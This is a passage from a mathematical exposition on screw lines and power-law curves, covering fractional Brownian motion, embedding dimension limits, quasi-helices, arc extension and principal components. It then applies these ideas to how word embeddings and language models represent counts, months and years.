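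The correlation does not depend on the length of the chords, so two adjacent chords of 1,000 steps have the same correlation as two of one step. Mandelbrot and Van Ness showed that no pair of chords over non-overlapping intervals has a larger correlation in absolute value. A gap between the chords weakens the correlation, but only slightly if the gap is short compared with the chords. For H = 0.75, two chords of 1,000 steps with a gap of 10 steps between them have correlation 0.410.

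For chords of fixed length the correlation does fade. The inner product of two unit-interval chords that start k steps apart is

½[(k + 1)^(2H) + (k − 1)^(2H) − 2k^(2H)] ≈ H(2H − 1)k^(2H−2).

At H = 0.75, the correlation is 0.119 for k = 10 and 0.0375 for k = 100. For H above ½, the correlations decay so slowly that their sum over all k is infinite, a property statisticians call long memory.

### The same shape at every scale

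Because (at)^H = a^H t^H, multiplying the parameter by a multiplies all distances by a^H. The curves x(at) and a^H x(t) therefore have the same distances and are congruent. On the Wiener spiral, the stretch from 0 to ¼ is an exact half-size copy of the stretch from 0 to 1. Replacing each function f(y) by f(y/4) enlarges the shorter stretch to the longer one, since it turns x(t) into x(4t) and doubles every distance.

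The straight line is the only other screw line with this self-similarity. Suppose that for every a > 0 there is a factor b(a) with F(at) = b(a)F(t). Then b(ac) = b(a)b(c), and since F is continuous, b(a) must be a power a^H. Setting t = 1 gives F(a) = F(1)a^H. Continuity at 0 requires H > 0, and the triangle inequality requires H ≤ 1, where H = 1 gives the straight line. Shiryaev reports Kolmogorov's version of this result for normally distributed processes.

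A curve in finitely many dimensions cannot be self-similar unless it is straight. Replacing t by at multiplies all its frequencies by a, and no finite list of non-zero frequencies stays the same for every a. A network's code has finitely many dimensions, so it can follow one of these power laws only approximately. However, Kahane constructed a curve in four dimensions on which the distance between the points at t and s stays within constant factors of √|t − s|.

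### Fractional Brownian motion

For each H there is a normally distributed process with mean zero whose covariance is the kernel of the curve,

½(|s|^(2H) + |t|^(2H) − |t − s|^(2H)).

Fractional Brownian motion has standard deviation |t|^H at time t. Mandelbrot and Van Ness gave it that name, and discovered while writing their paper that Kolmogorov had already considered it implicitly. In the personal account *Benoît Mandelbrot and Fractional Brownian Motion*, Taqqu (2013), who was Mandelbrot's student, credits Mandelbrot with recognising its importance.

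Mandelbrot's interest came from river data. The hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst had studied the yearly levels of the Nile using the rescaled range, the range of the cumulative sums divided by the standard deviation of the data. If the years were independent with finite variance, this ratio should grow like n^½ over n years. Hurst found that it grew faster, like n^H with H between ½ and 1. Fractional Brownian motion explains this growth by positive correlations, even between distant years. Taqqu notes that some hydrologists instead attribute it to changes in the river's statistics over time.

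Kolmogorov's 1941 work on turbulence gives H = 1/3. In a strongly turbulent flow, the mean squared difference in velocity between two points grows as the 2/3 power of their distance over a wide range of scales. The corresponding energy spectrum falls off as the −5/3 power of frequency, which matches the exponent −1 − 2H for the squared radii.

The sinusoidal encoding of 2017 is close to the other end of the family, where H tends to 0. Its logarithmically spaced frequencies give a density of squared radii proportional to 1/w at frequency w, the limit of w^(−1−2H). In this limit a logarithm replaces the power law, so the encoding's squared distance grows like log t.

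## How many dimensions a screw line needs

A screw line's spectrum determines how many dimensions it needs. The helix needs three, and the Wiener spiral needs infinitely many. Von Neumann and Schoenberg proved that a screw line fits in finitely many dimensions exactly when γ increases at only finitely many points. With m positive frequencies, the curve needs 2m dimensions, or 2m + 1 if it also has a drift.

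Part of this follows from the normal form, in which every screw line in finitely many dimensions consists of finitely many circles and perhaps a drift. Since F determines γ, γ can increase only at the frequencies of these motions. It remains to check that the curve doesn't fit into fewer dimensions. If it did, some combination of its coordinates would be constant:

Σ (a_k cos w_k t + b_k sin w_k t) + ct = constant for all t.

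The sum is bounded, so c = 0. Multiply both sides by cos w_k t for one k and average over a very long stretch of t. Every term averages to zero except the one with a_k, which gives a_k/2, so a_k = 0. Multiplying by sin w_k t instead gives b_k = 0.

A screw line that needs an odd number of dimensions therefore has a drift, and one that needs an even number is bounded. In three dimensions the only bounded screw line is a flat circle, so the seam of a tennis ball, a smooth, symmetrical closed curve on a sphere, is not a screw line at any speed. If a three-dimensional plot of a code shows a curve like this, either the code is not a screw line or the plot leaves out some of its dimensions.

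A piece of a screw line needs as many dimensions as the whole curve. Tingley proved that a screw line in n dimensions defined only for t between −a and a extends to all t in exactly one way, and that the extension stays in the space the piece spans. Every arc of the Wiener spiral, however short, therefore needs infinitely many dimensions.

A count code has only separate points, which changes the arithmetic in two ways. First, the frequency π needs one dimension instead of two, because at whole numbers the point only alternates between two positions. Second, n + 1 points always fit in n dimensions. On the power-law curves, where F(t) = |t|^H with H between 0 and 1, they need all n. A combination Σ c_i x(t_i) with weights that sum to zero has squared length

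∫ |Σ c_i e^{iwt_i}|²/w² dγ,

and since these spectra contain every frequency, the integral is zero only if all the weights are. The counts from 0 to 150 therefore need 150 dimensions for every such H, although a few of these may account for most of the variation over a limited range.

### Limits on growth and decay

With finitely many frequencies, the squared distance is

F(t)² = v²t² + Σ 2R_k²(1 − cos w_k t),

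where v is the speed of the drift and R_k is the radius of the k-th circle. Let R² be the sum of the squared radii. Then F(t)² is always between v²t² and v²t² + 4R², so the distance either stays bounded or ends up growing in proportion to t. A power |t|^H with H between 0 and 1 does neither, and nor does a logarithm.

A screw line in finitely many dimensions also cannot have inner products that tend to zero with distance. Without a drift, its kernel measured from the centre is k(t) = Σ R_k² cos w_k t. The average of k(t)² over all t is ½ΣR_k⁴, which is at least R⁴/(2m), so k(t) cannot tend to zero. The exponential, Gaussian, Cauchy and band-limited kernels all tend to zero, so their curves need infinitely many dimensions.

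The same average limits how different a code's vectors for distant values can be. Dividing it by R⁴ and taking the square root shows that the typical cosine between two of the vectors is at least 1/√(2m), where 2m is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, about as many as Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for its character count, the minimum is 0.41. The sinusoidal encoding of 2017 has 512 dimensions and circles of equal size, and its typical cosine is exactly the minimum, 0.044.

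### Near-returns

A point moving around a circle returns exactly to its start after each period. If it moves around two circles at once, with periods 1 and √2, it never returns exactly, because no t > 0 is a whole multiple of both periods, but it comes very close. At t = 99, it has made 99 turns around the first circle and about 70.004 around the second.

Every bounded screw line in finitely many dimensions comes arbitrarily close to its start in this way. The reason is Dirichlet's approximation theorem, which has a short proof. Pick a step s and a whole number N, and consider the parameters 0, s, 2s, …, N^m s. At each of them, record the fraction of a turn that each circle has made since its last whole turn. These m fractions are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional cube with side 1. Cut the cube into N^m small cubes with side 1/N. Since there are N^m + 1 points, two of them lie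 in the same small cube. Let t be the difference between their parameters. Over this difference every circle makes a whole number of turns, to within 1/N of a turn, so

F(t)² = Σ 4R_k² sin²(w_k t/2) ≤ 4R² sin²(π/N).

There is a near-return at some t between s and N^m s. Because s can be as large as we like, there are infinitely many near-returns.

For counts, we take s = 1 and treat two counts as too close if their points are less than R/2 apart. The smallest N that guarantees a distance below R/2 is 13, so a code with m frequencies has a near-return by 13^m. The table compares this limit with codes made of m equal circles, which may not be the best possible codes.

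| Frequencies | Dimensions | Near-return by | Periods in an example | First near-return of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 169 | 86 and 8.6 | 86 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,197 | 344, 49.1 and 7.02 | 344 |

In the second example, any two different counts less than 86 apart have codes at least 0.501R apart. After 86 counts, both circles have made a whole number of turns, so the code repeats. The number of counts a code can keep apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a few frequencies are enough for a range like 1 to 150.

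Adding a drift prevents near-returns but takes one more dimension. If the second example also climbs by 0.006R per count, the climb alone puts counts that differ by 86 or more at least 0.516R apart. This five-dimensional code keeps any two counts at least R/2 apart, however high they go, and it climbs only 0.9R over 150 counts.

A bounded curve with infinitely many frequencies can still return arbitrarily close to its start. This happens whenever the spectrum is a list of separate frequencies and the squared radii have a finite sum, because Dirichlet's argument applies to any finite number of the circles, and the rest together contribute as little as we like. The screw line of the Riemann zeta function, which lies on a sphere, therefore also returns arbitrarily close to its start. A bounded curve can avoid near-returns only if part of its spectrum is continuous.

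### Exact power laws under other rules for distance

Fréchet's rule, which takes the largest difference between matching coordinates, can realise distances that are impossible in Hilbert space. This raises the question of whether some such rule could fit a power law into finitely many dimensions. Mathematicians call a set a snowflake when the distance d between its points is replaced by d^H, for some H between 0 and 1. Walsberg (2015), in *Isometric Embeddability of Snowflakes*, proved that no snowflake of a set with positive Hausdorff dimension, such as an interval, fits exactly into a Euclidean space.

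*Isometric embeddings of snowflakes into finite-dimensional Banach spaces* (Le Donne, Rajala and Walsberg, 2016) extended this to every norm, meaning every rule for length that scales in proportion to the vector and obeys the triangle inequality. For each H and each number of dimensions n, there is a number N such that no snowflake with N or more points fits exactly into any n-dimensional normed space. An exact power-law code for N or more counts is therefore impossible in n dimensions, whichever norm is used to measure distance.

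The proof uses a limit on the angles of triangles in a snowflake. Let a, b and c be the sides of a triangle in a snowflake with H = ½. Their squares are the original distances, which obey the triangle inequality, so c² ≤ a² + b² and no angle is larger than 90°. For H = 0.75 the limit is about 114°, and for every H below 1 it is less than 180°. But any large enough set of points in n dimensions contains three that form an angle as close to 180° as we like. For other norms, Le Donne and colleagues measure the angles with an ordinary inner product whose unit ball approximates the norm's.

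For H = ½, many points can still fit. The 2^n corners of an n-dimensional unit cube are an example, because the distance between two corners is the square root of the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

Le Donne and colleagues also show that for an infinite set and a fixed number of dimensions, the error has a positive minimum, so approximations can improve indefinitely only if the number of dimensions keeps growing.

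### Approximation within constant factors

A quasi-helix is a curve whose distances stay within constant factors of those on a screw line. For a power law, this means

A|t − s|^H ≤ ‖x(t) − x(s)‖ ≤ B|t − s|^H

for some positive constants A and B. The ratio B/A is the distortion, and it equals 1 if the distances are exact up to scale.

The Koch curve is an example in the plane. To draw it, one replaces the middle third of a segment with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, then does the same to each of the four new segments, and so on. Each of the four pieces is a third the size of the whole. If the moving point takes a quarter of the time to cross each piece, a parameter difference of 4^(−k) corresponds to a distance of about 3^(−k), so H = log 3/log 4 ≈ 0.79.

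Assouad (1983), in *Lipschitz Embeddings into Rn*, generalised this curve and found that, for H between 0 and 1, the smallest possible number of dimensions is the smallest whole number greater than 1/H. If a curve consists of l copies of itself, each scaled by l^(−H), each copy takes up about l^(−nH) of the available volume in n dimensions. All l copies fit only if nH is at least 1. If nH is exactly 1, the copies have to fill the space, and Assouad proved that they cannot do so while keeping the required distances. The curve therefore needs two dimensions for H = 0.75, three for H = ½ and eleven for H = 0.1.

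The case H = ½ in the plane also follows from a 1961 theorem of Besicovitch and Schoenberg. Any continuous plane curve that does not cross itself can be divided into pieces so that the sum of their squared chord lengths is as small as one likes. On a quasi-helix with H = ½, however, the sum over the stretch from 0 to 1 is at least A² for every division.

When H is just above ½, the plane is enough, but the distortion is large. Naor and Ren (2026) collect the best known bounds for H = ½ + ε in *A threshold phenomenon for embeddings of Euclidean snowflakes*. Up to constant factors, the smallest possible distortion in the plane is between 1/√ε and 1/ε, and its exact rate of growth as ε shrinks is an open question. They also prove that if the number of dimensions is a suitable constant times 1/H, the distortion stays below a fixed limit however small H is.

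Such constructions can have poor constants. For H = ½, Assouad describes a curve in three dimensions built from 144 copies of itself, each one-twelfth the size. A rough hand calculation bounds its distortion by 2,184.

Another of Assouad's constructions uses circles with geometrically spaced frequencies. For H = ½, each circle can have four times the frequency and half the radius of the one before, in a list that is infinite in both directions. The distance between the points with parameters s and t comes mainly from circles with periods near |t − s|, because much faster circles are small and much slower ones have hardly turned. Circles far apart in the list can therefore share a plane. If there are enough planes and the circles are assigned to them in repeating order, the distances stay within constant factors of |t − s|^H. The curve is no longer a screw line, because the contributions of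 circles in the same plane can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on where the two points are on the curve.

### How accuracy improves with more dimensions

Assouad and L. A. Shepp asked whether a quasi-helix in enough dimensions can approximate the Wiener spiral with a distortion close to 1. Kahane's *Hélices et quasi-hélices* (1981) proved that it can. Talagrand's *Approximating a helix in finitely many dimensions* (1992) restates the theorem with a constant K such that the relative error in the distances is at most K/p in p dimensions. The order 1/p is the best possible, so halving the error takes about twice as many dimensions.

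Kahane's construction adapts the count code that takes each step in a new direction. It uses N perpendicular directions, where N is a power of 2, and when they run out it starts again with the first. Any N successive steps are then still perpendicular, so counts up to N apart have exactly the right distance. The signs of the steps determine the longer distances. For N = 4, the first sixteen signs are the rows of a Walsh matrix:

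| Steps | Signs along the four directions | Position after these steps | Squared distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | + + + + | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 5–8 | + − + − | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 |
| 9–12 | + + − − | (3, 1, 1, −1) | 12 |
| 13–16 | + − − + | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 16 |

The rows are perpendicular to one another, so the four groups of steps form four perpendicular steps of length 2. After step 16 the same rows recur, some with all their signs reversed, under a rule that repeats the pattern at larger and larger scales.

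Kahane later proved that the four-dimensional version is a quasi-helix, although its distances only roughly match those of the Wiener spiral. Count 17 is at distance 5 from the start, compared with √17 ≈ 4.12 on the Wiener spiral. Counts 22 and 42 are 2 apart and counts 0 and 20 are 5.29 apart, while on the Wiener spiral both pairs would be √20 ≈ 4.47 apart. Because these two distances differ, no rigid motion adds 20 to every count.

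The code loses this invariance, but it never has a near-return, even with only four dimensions and no steady drift. An exact screw line in finitely many dimensions must either have near-returns or drift steadily. With more dimensions, the distance between the codes of two values with a given difference varies less.

Talagrand proved that for every H between 0 and 1 the error tends to zero as the number of dimensions, p, grows. For H = ½, his upper bound on the error is K/√p, which is weaker than Kahane's. Halving this bound takes four times as many dimensions. Naor and Neiman (2010), in *Assouad's theorem with dimension independent of the snowflaking*, note that Talagrand's result is not sharp. For H other than ½, Talagrand had no useful lower bound on the error.

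## What a limited range of values can reveal

A network that counts the characters in a line meets no count beyond the longest line, so a measured code covers at most an arc of a screw line. Krein studied such pieces. A screw arc is a continuous curve x(t), with t in some interval, for which the inner product

⟨x(t + u) − x(u), x(s + u) − x(u)⟩

does not depend on u, as long as all the parameters stay in the interval. In a real Hilbert space this again means that distances depend only on the difference of the parameters. An arc over an interval of length L gives F(t) for differences up to L.

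### Continuing the arc

An arc covering counts 0, 1 and 2 does not determine the distance from count 0 to count 3. Suppose F(1) = 1 and F(2) = √2, so that the three counts form a right angle at count 1. We can put count 1 at the origin, count 0 at (1, 0, 0) and count 2 at (0, 1, 0). Count 3 must be 1 from count 2 and √2 from count 1, so it can be at (cos θ, 1, sin θ) for any angle θ. Its squared distance from count 0 is 3 − 2 cos θ, which can be anything from 1 to 5.

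| Continuation | F(3)² | F(4)² | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round a square | 1 | 0 | π/2 |
| New direction each step | 3 | 4 | all |
| Up a staircase | 5 | 8 | drift and π |

The same step works for any number of counts. The distances among counts 0 to N − 1 match those among counts 1 to N, so a rigid motion carries the first set onto the second. We put count N + 1 where this motion sends count N. The new count's distances from counts 1 to N are then correct, and its distance from count 0 defines F(N + 1). Repeating the step continues the code indefinitely.

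For a continuous arc, we can do this on finer and finer grids of parameters. By the triangle inequality, |F(s) − F(t)| is at most F(|s − t|), so the extended functions can't oscillate faster and faster as the grid shrinks. Some subsequence therefore converges to a screw function on the whole line, which means that every screw arc continues to a full screw line. This is Krein's extension theorem, which Suzuki states for screw functions.

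An arc often has more than one continuation. *Extension of positive definite functions* (2012) gives Krein's result that an invariant inner product has either exactly one continuation or at least a one-parameter family of them. The same holds for distances, because if F₁² and F₂² both continue the arc, so does every weighted average of them. Krein and Heinz Langer described all the continuations in *Continuation of Hermitian positive definite functions and related questions* (2014).

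### Different frequencies on the same arc

From count 0 to count 150, the count code that takes each step in a new direction moves from one corner of a 150-dimensional cube to the opposite corner. After that, it could keep adding new directions, or it could remove e₁, then e₂ and so on, and return to its start at count 300. In the second case, count 100 is e₁ + … + e₁₀₀ and count 200 is e₅₁ + … + e₁₅₀. These differ in 100 coordinates, so their squared distance is 100, which equals the difference between the counts. The first 151 vectors are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the code will keep moving away or return.

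The continuous version is an arc of the Wiener spiral. For |t| ≤ L,

|t| = Σ (4L/π²k²)(1 − cos(πkt/L)), where k runs over the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, …

The right-hand side is the squared distance on a closed curve with period 2L, made of circles with frequencies π/L, 3π/L, 5π/L and so on. The Wiener spiral has a flat, continuous spectrum. Over any stretch of length L, the two curves have exactly the same distances between points, and so do closed curves of this kind with longer periods. If the arc runs from t = 0 to t = 1, the slowest circle could therefore have any period of 2 or more.

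Knowing the radius of the curve can make it possible to determine the rest of the curve from an arc. Langer, Langer and Sasvári worked out the case F(t)² = 2|t| for curves that stay on a unit sphere around the origin in *Continuations of Hermitian Indefinite Functions and Corresponding Canonical Systems*. An arc shorter than 2 has infinitely many continuations on the sphere, but an arc of length 2 has only one, because its ends are diametrically opposite. Hence x(t + 2) = −x(t), and the curve is a loop with period 4.

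On all these curves F² has a corner at t = 0. In *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions*, Jorgensen, Pedersen and Tian (2015) found similar alternatives for the exponential kernel, which also has a corner there. They proved that a kernel has only one continuation if it is analytic near 0, meaning it equals a power series there. Its derivatives at 0 then give the averages of w², w⁴ and so on over the spectrum, and these averages determine the spectrum. The result also applies to distances because ½(F²)″ is itself such a kernel, with spectral measure γ. The Gaussian and Cauchy kernels are analytic, and so is F² for every curve with finitely many frequencies, which agrees with Tingley's theorem.

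If the codes for N + 1 consecutive whole numbers span fewer than N dimensions, they determine the codes for all later numbers. One of the chords between neighbouring codes must be a linear combination of the chords before it. Shifting every number by the same amount preserves the distances between codes, so the same coefficients give the next chord from the ones before it, and so on.

However, this uniqueness requires exact distances. Slepian (1976), in *On Bandwidth*, notes that a signal with no frequencies above a fixed limit is completely predictable from any small piece. He argues that a useful model should not let measurable quantities depend on differences too small to measure. A circle of radius 1 and period 300 needs two dimensions, and a curve made of two circles of radius 0.707 and periods 275 and 330 needs four, but over 150 counts their distances differ by little more than 1 per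 cent at most. At a difference of 1,650 counts, a point on the single circle has made five and a half turns and is at distance 2 from its start, while a point on the other curve is exactly back at its start.

### Principal components are not frequencies

The sine-wave coordinates of the Wiener spiral do not show its frequencies, and neither do its principal components. Let g(t) be the coordinate along one principal component of an arc from 0 to L, with the average subtracted. It satisfies

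λg(s) = constant − ½ ∫₀ᴸ |s − t| g(t) dt,

where λ is proportional to the variance along that component. Differentiating twice gives λg″ = −g, so g is a sinusoid. Its slope is zero at both ends, which leaves g(t) = cos(nπt/L) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variation.

These waves have periods of 300, 150 and 100 over 150 counts, and of 200, 100 and 67 over 100 counts of the same code. The periods depend only on the length of the interval.

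Even when the curve has a few definite frequencies, the components can mix them. Suppose the curve combines two circles of radius 1, in perpendicular planes, with periods 300 and 150, and we observe counts 0 to 150, half the longer period. Let θ be the angle on the slow circle, measured from the middle of the range, so it runs from −90° to 90°. The four coordinates are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. On this symmetric range the sines are uncorrelated with the cosines, so we can treat them separately.

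Both sin θ and sin 2θ have variance 0.5, and their covariance is 4/(3π) ≈ 0.424. Their principal components are therefore their sum and difference, each divided by √2, with variances 0.924 and 0.076. For cos θ and cos 2θ, the variances are 0.095 and 0.5 and the covariance is 0.212, so the principal components have variances 0.591 and 0.004.

| Component, apart from a constant | Share over half the longest period |
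|---|---|
| 0.707 sin θ + 0.707 sin 2θ | 58.0% |
| 0.393 cos θ + 0.919 cos 2θ | 37.0% |
| 0.707 sin θ − 0.707 sin 2θ | 4.7% |
| 0.919 cos θ − 0.393 cos 2θ | 0.2% |

The leading component contains the two frequencies in equal parts. Its lowest and highest points are 89 counts apart, which suggests a period of about 179, but neither circle has that period. Over all 300 counts, the four coordinates would be uncorrelated, and each would account for a quarter of the variation.

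Two components capture 95 per cent of the variation, but the curve projected onto them is no longer a screw arc. Neighbouring counts are all equally far apart on the full curve, whereas on the projected curve they are about 1.45 times as far apart in the middle as at the ends. Discarding the other components therefore makes the code look finer in the middle than at the ends.

### The effective number of dimensions

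An arc of a screw line spans as many dimensions as the whole curve, but most of its variation may lie in far fewer. Suppose the curve has no frequency above W cycles per unit, so w ≤ 2πW, and we observe it over a length T. If all its frequencies were multiples of 1/T, it would have at most WT circles, which would need at most 2WT dimensions. A constant offset from the origin would add one more, making 2WT + 1.

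Other frequencies do not complete a whole number of turns in the interval, so this count needs a better argument. Take a curve whose squared radii are spread evenly over all frequencies up to W. Apart from scale, its kernel is

S(t − s) = sin(2πW(t − s))/(π(t − s)).

The curve's components on the interval, measured from the centre of the sphere, are functions g with ∫₀ᵀ S(t − s)g(s) ds = λg(t). Each accounts for a share λ/(2WT) of the curve's mean squared distance from the centre. From 1960 onwards, Henry Landau, Henry Pollak and David Slepian studied the same equation to find how much of a band-limited signal's energy can lie in a given interval. Each λ is the fraction of one such signal's energy that lies in the interval, so it is between 0 and 1.

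The sum of all the λ is the integral of S(0) = 2W over the interval, which is 2WT. The sum of their squares is the double integral of S², and for all but small WT this gives

Σ λ(1 − λ) ≈ [ln(4πWT) + 1.58]/π².

Any λ well away from 0 and 1 adds noticeably to this sum. The sum grows only logarithmically, so nearly all the λ must be close to 0 or 1. Since they add up to 2WT, about 2WT of them are close to 1.

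Landau and Pollak's *Prolate Spheroidal Wave Functions, Fourier Analysis and Uncertainty* (1962) showed that if a band-limited signal has a small amount of energy outside the interval, a combination of ⌊2WT⌋ + 1 of these functions approximates it with a squared error less than 12 times that energy.

For a short range the change from 1 to 0 is gradual. With 150 counts and no period shorter than 59, 2WT is about 5.1, and the values are:

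| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.748 | 0.320 | 0.061 | 0.006 |

Five components account for 92 per cent of the total and six for almost 99 per cent.

For large WT, the number of λ between ε and 1 − ε is, to leading order,

(2/π²) ln(πWT) ln(1/ε − 1).

Karnik, Romberg and Davenport (2020), in *Improved bounds for the eigenvalues of prolate spheroidal wave functions*, proved bounds of this form that hold for every WT. For 1,000 whole-number parameters and W = 1/8, so that 2WT = 250, they computed that 244 values are at least 0.999, 744 are at most 0.001, and 12 lie between. The leading term alone would give about 8 intermediate values. *Thomson's Multitaper Method Revisited* (2021) also reports 12 intermediate values for 10,000 parameters and W = 1/100, where 2WT = 200.

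More precise measurements therefore reveal few extra dimensions. Reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the width of the transition. Slepian proved that, for any fixed precision, the number of dimensions per unit of length tends to 2W as the interval grows.

A curve whose weight is spread unevenly below W may need fewer dimensions, but it can't need many more. In the sinusoidal encoding of 2017, the fastest circle has w = 1. Over 150 positions, 2WT is 150/π ≈ 48, so about 50 of the 512 dimensions hold nearly all the variation.

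Conversely, the highest frequency in a screw-like code for 150 counts with six effective dimensions must be at least about one cycle per 60 counts. It could be much higher, because a single fast circle takes only two dimensions.

### Three tests for a screw arc

The most direct test is to make a table of the squared distances between all pairs of values and check whether each diagonal is constant. If the distances within any diagonal vary by more than the measurement error, the code is not a screw arc. A constant diagonal next to the main one shows only that the steps are equally long. The far diagonals have few entries. With 150 values, only ten pairs differ by 140, and they all compare one end of the range with the other.

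If the measured vectors for values m and n have independent errors with mean squared lengths s_m² and s_n², noise increases their squared distance by s_m² + s_n² on average. Equal errors raise all the diagonals by the same amount, as if each value had a small extra direction of its own. Unequal errors, which can arise when rare counts are averaged over few tokens, make the entries along a diagonal vary even if the underlying code is exact. One remedy is to split the tokens into two halves, compute each chord separately in each half, and take the inner product of the two results, so that independent errors cancel on average.

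Constant diagonals show that the observed vectors form a screw arc, but many sets of frequencies may fit it. To look for particular ones, one can fit

x(n) ≈ c + vn + Σ (a_k cos w_k n + b_k sin w_k n),

where c, v, a_k and b_k are vectors. For a screw arc, all of these except c must be perpendicular to one another, and a_k and b_k must be equally long for each k. A close fit alone proves little, since 150 values have an exact fit with periods 150, 75, 50 and so on down to 2, whatever the vectors are. If a few frequencies fit closely and the vectors meet all these conditions, the code is close to a screw arc over the observed range.

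A curve may fail the test only because the wrong frequencies were used. For example, an arc of the Wiener spiral fails if one takes the frequencies from its principal components, because each cosine lacks its matching sine. Slow circles are also hard to test. Over an eighth of a turn, only 1 per cent of a circle's variation lies in the direction in which it bends, so a little noise makes it indistinguishable from a straight drift.

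The remaining test is whether a single matrix A and vector b give x(n + 1) ≈ Ax(n) + b for every n. It doesn't require choosing the frequencies in advance, because they are the angles of A's complex eigenvalues. A good fit to any such map means little unless there are clearly more values of n than dimensions. A stricter version fits A and b on some of the counts and checks them on the rest.

The map must also preserve lengths. On the ellipse (2 cos t, sin t), the matrix that sends (a, b) to (−2b, a/2) advances every point by a quarter of a period. Its eigenvalues are i and −i, as for a circle, but it doubles some lengths and halves others. One therefore has to check that the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions, are all 1 on the space the code spans. Ordinary least squares tends to make them too small when the vectors are noisy, so an exact screw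 arc can appear to shrink. Fitting the best rigid motion instead avoids this bias.

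## Why translation symmetry in text produces nearly screw-like codes

A language model's code for months or years can be nearly a screw line even though nothing in the model's design forces it to be. Karkada and colleagues trace the shape to the text, where the time between two dates largely determines how often they occur near each other. They prove what this pattern implies for word embeddings, simpler models that learn one fixed vector per word, and then compare the results with a language model.

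### From word counts to vectors

Let P_i be the probability of word i in a large body of text, and let P_ij be the probability that two words drawn from the same short stretch of text are i and j. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from independence:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

Two words that occur together twice as often as expected by chance have the entry 2/3, and two that occur together half as often as expected have −2/3. All entries lie between −2 and 2, and those near zero are close to log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)).

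Training a word embedding such as word2vec approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible. In d dimensions, the best choice uses the d leading eigenvectors of M. Word i's coordinate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is √λ times the eigenvector's i-th entry. If M is positive and there are enough dimensions, the inner products equal the entries of M exactly.

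Now take a family of words with positions x_i on a scale, such as years, and suppose that P_ij/(P_iP_j) depends only on the distance between x_i and x_j. Then so does M_ij, and we can write it as C(|x_i − x_j|). The inner products of the vectors are therefore invariant, so the vectors lie on a bounded screw line with

F(t)² = 2[C(0) − C(t)].

What remains is to find the principal components, which are what researchers usually plot.

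### Months and other cyclic concepts

Number the months from 0 to 11 and let C(d) be the entry of M for months d apart, counted round the calendar. To find the eigenvectors, multiply M by a cosine that makes n full turns in a year. Since C(d) = C(−d), the sine terms cancel and

Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πnj/12) = λ_n cos(2πni/12), with λ_n = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The cosine is therefore an eigenvector and, by the same calculation, so is the sine, with the same eigenvalue. Together they form a circle of radius √(λ_n/6). There are five such circles, for n from 1 to 5, and one more coordinate that alternates between two values from month to month. Subtracting the average removes the constant eigenvector, n = 0. Because the observations cover the whole cycle, the principal components have the true frequencies of the screw line.

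Karkada and colleagues found that C for months of the year falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. They sum over successive years because a mention of January near April may refer to the January before or the one after. If the decay length is two months, λ₁ is 1.99, λ₂ is 0.83 and λ₃ is 0.46, so the annual circle accounts for half the variation and the half-yearly circle for a fifth. In a plot of the three leading components, one coordinate of the half-yearly circle bends the annual circle up and down twice, forming a saddle that several papers compare to a Pringle.

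The diagonal of M does not fit the exponential curve, because a word's co-occurrence with itself follows different rules. This has little effect on the geometry, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts every eigenvalue by that number and leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged.

### Years and other open ranges

Years do not wrap round, so sines and cosines with whole numbers of turns no longer work. For the kernel C(t) = e^(−t/s), where s is the decay length, there is still an exact solution if we treat the years as a continuous range. Scale the range to run from −1 to 1. A principal component φ, with the average subtracted, satisfies

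λφ(x) = ∫ e^(−|x−y|/s) φ(y) dy − constant.

Differentiating twice turns the integral back into φ, because the exponential has a corner at y = x:

φ″ = −k²φ + constant, with λ = 2s/(1 + s²k²).

So φ is a sine, or a cosine minus its average, and up to an overall scale its amplitude is

√λ = √(2s/(1 + s²k²)).

The ends of the range determine which wavenumbers k are possible. At x = 1 every other point lies to the left, so the integral falls at exactly the rate 1/s there, and the opposite holds at x = −1. Substituting the sine and the cosine gives

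tan k = −sk for the sines, and tan k = k/(1 + s(1 + s)k²) for the cosines.

Each condition has infinitely many solutions, and the sines and cosines alternate as k increases.

For example, with a range of 200 years and a decay length of 50 years, one unit of x is 100 years, so s = 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the components of an arc of the Wiener spiral over the same 200 years.

| Component | k | Amplitude | Period in years | Share of variation | Wiener spiral: period | Wiener spiral: share |
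|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine) | 2.289 | 0.658 | 275 | 34.8% | 400 | 60.8% |
| 2 (cosine) | 3.474 | 0.499 | 181 | 20.0% | 200 | 15.2% |
| 3 (sine) | 5.087 | 0.366 | 124 | 10.7% | 133 | 6.8% |
| 4 (cosine) | 6.480 | 0.295 | 97 | 7.0% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 5 (sine) | 8.096 | 0.240 | 78 | 4.6% | 80 | 2.4% |
| 6 (cosine) | 9.561 | 0.205 | 66 | 3.4% | 67 | 1.7% |

As on the Wiener spiral, these periods depend on the range and are not frequencies of the code. If we take only 100 of the 200 years, the first component's period drops from 275 years to 155.

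The first sine also reaches its extremes before the ends of the range, 69 years either side of the middle, so a plot of the first two components is a horseshoe whose tips curl inwards.

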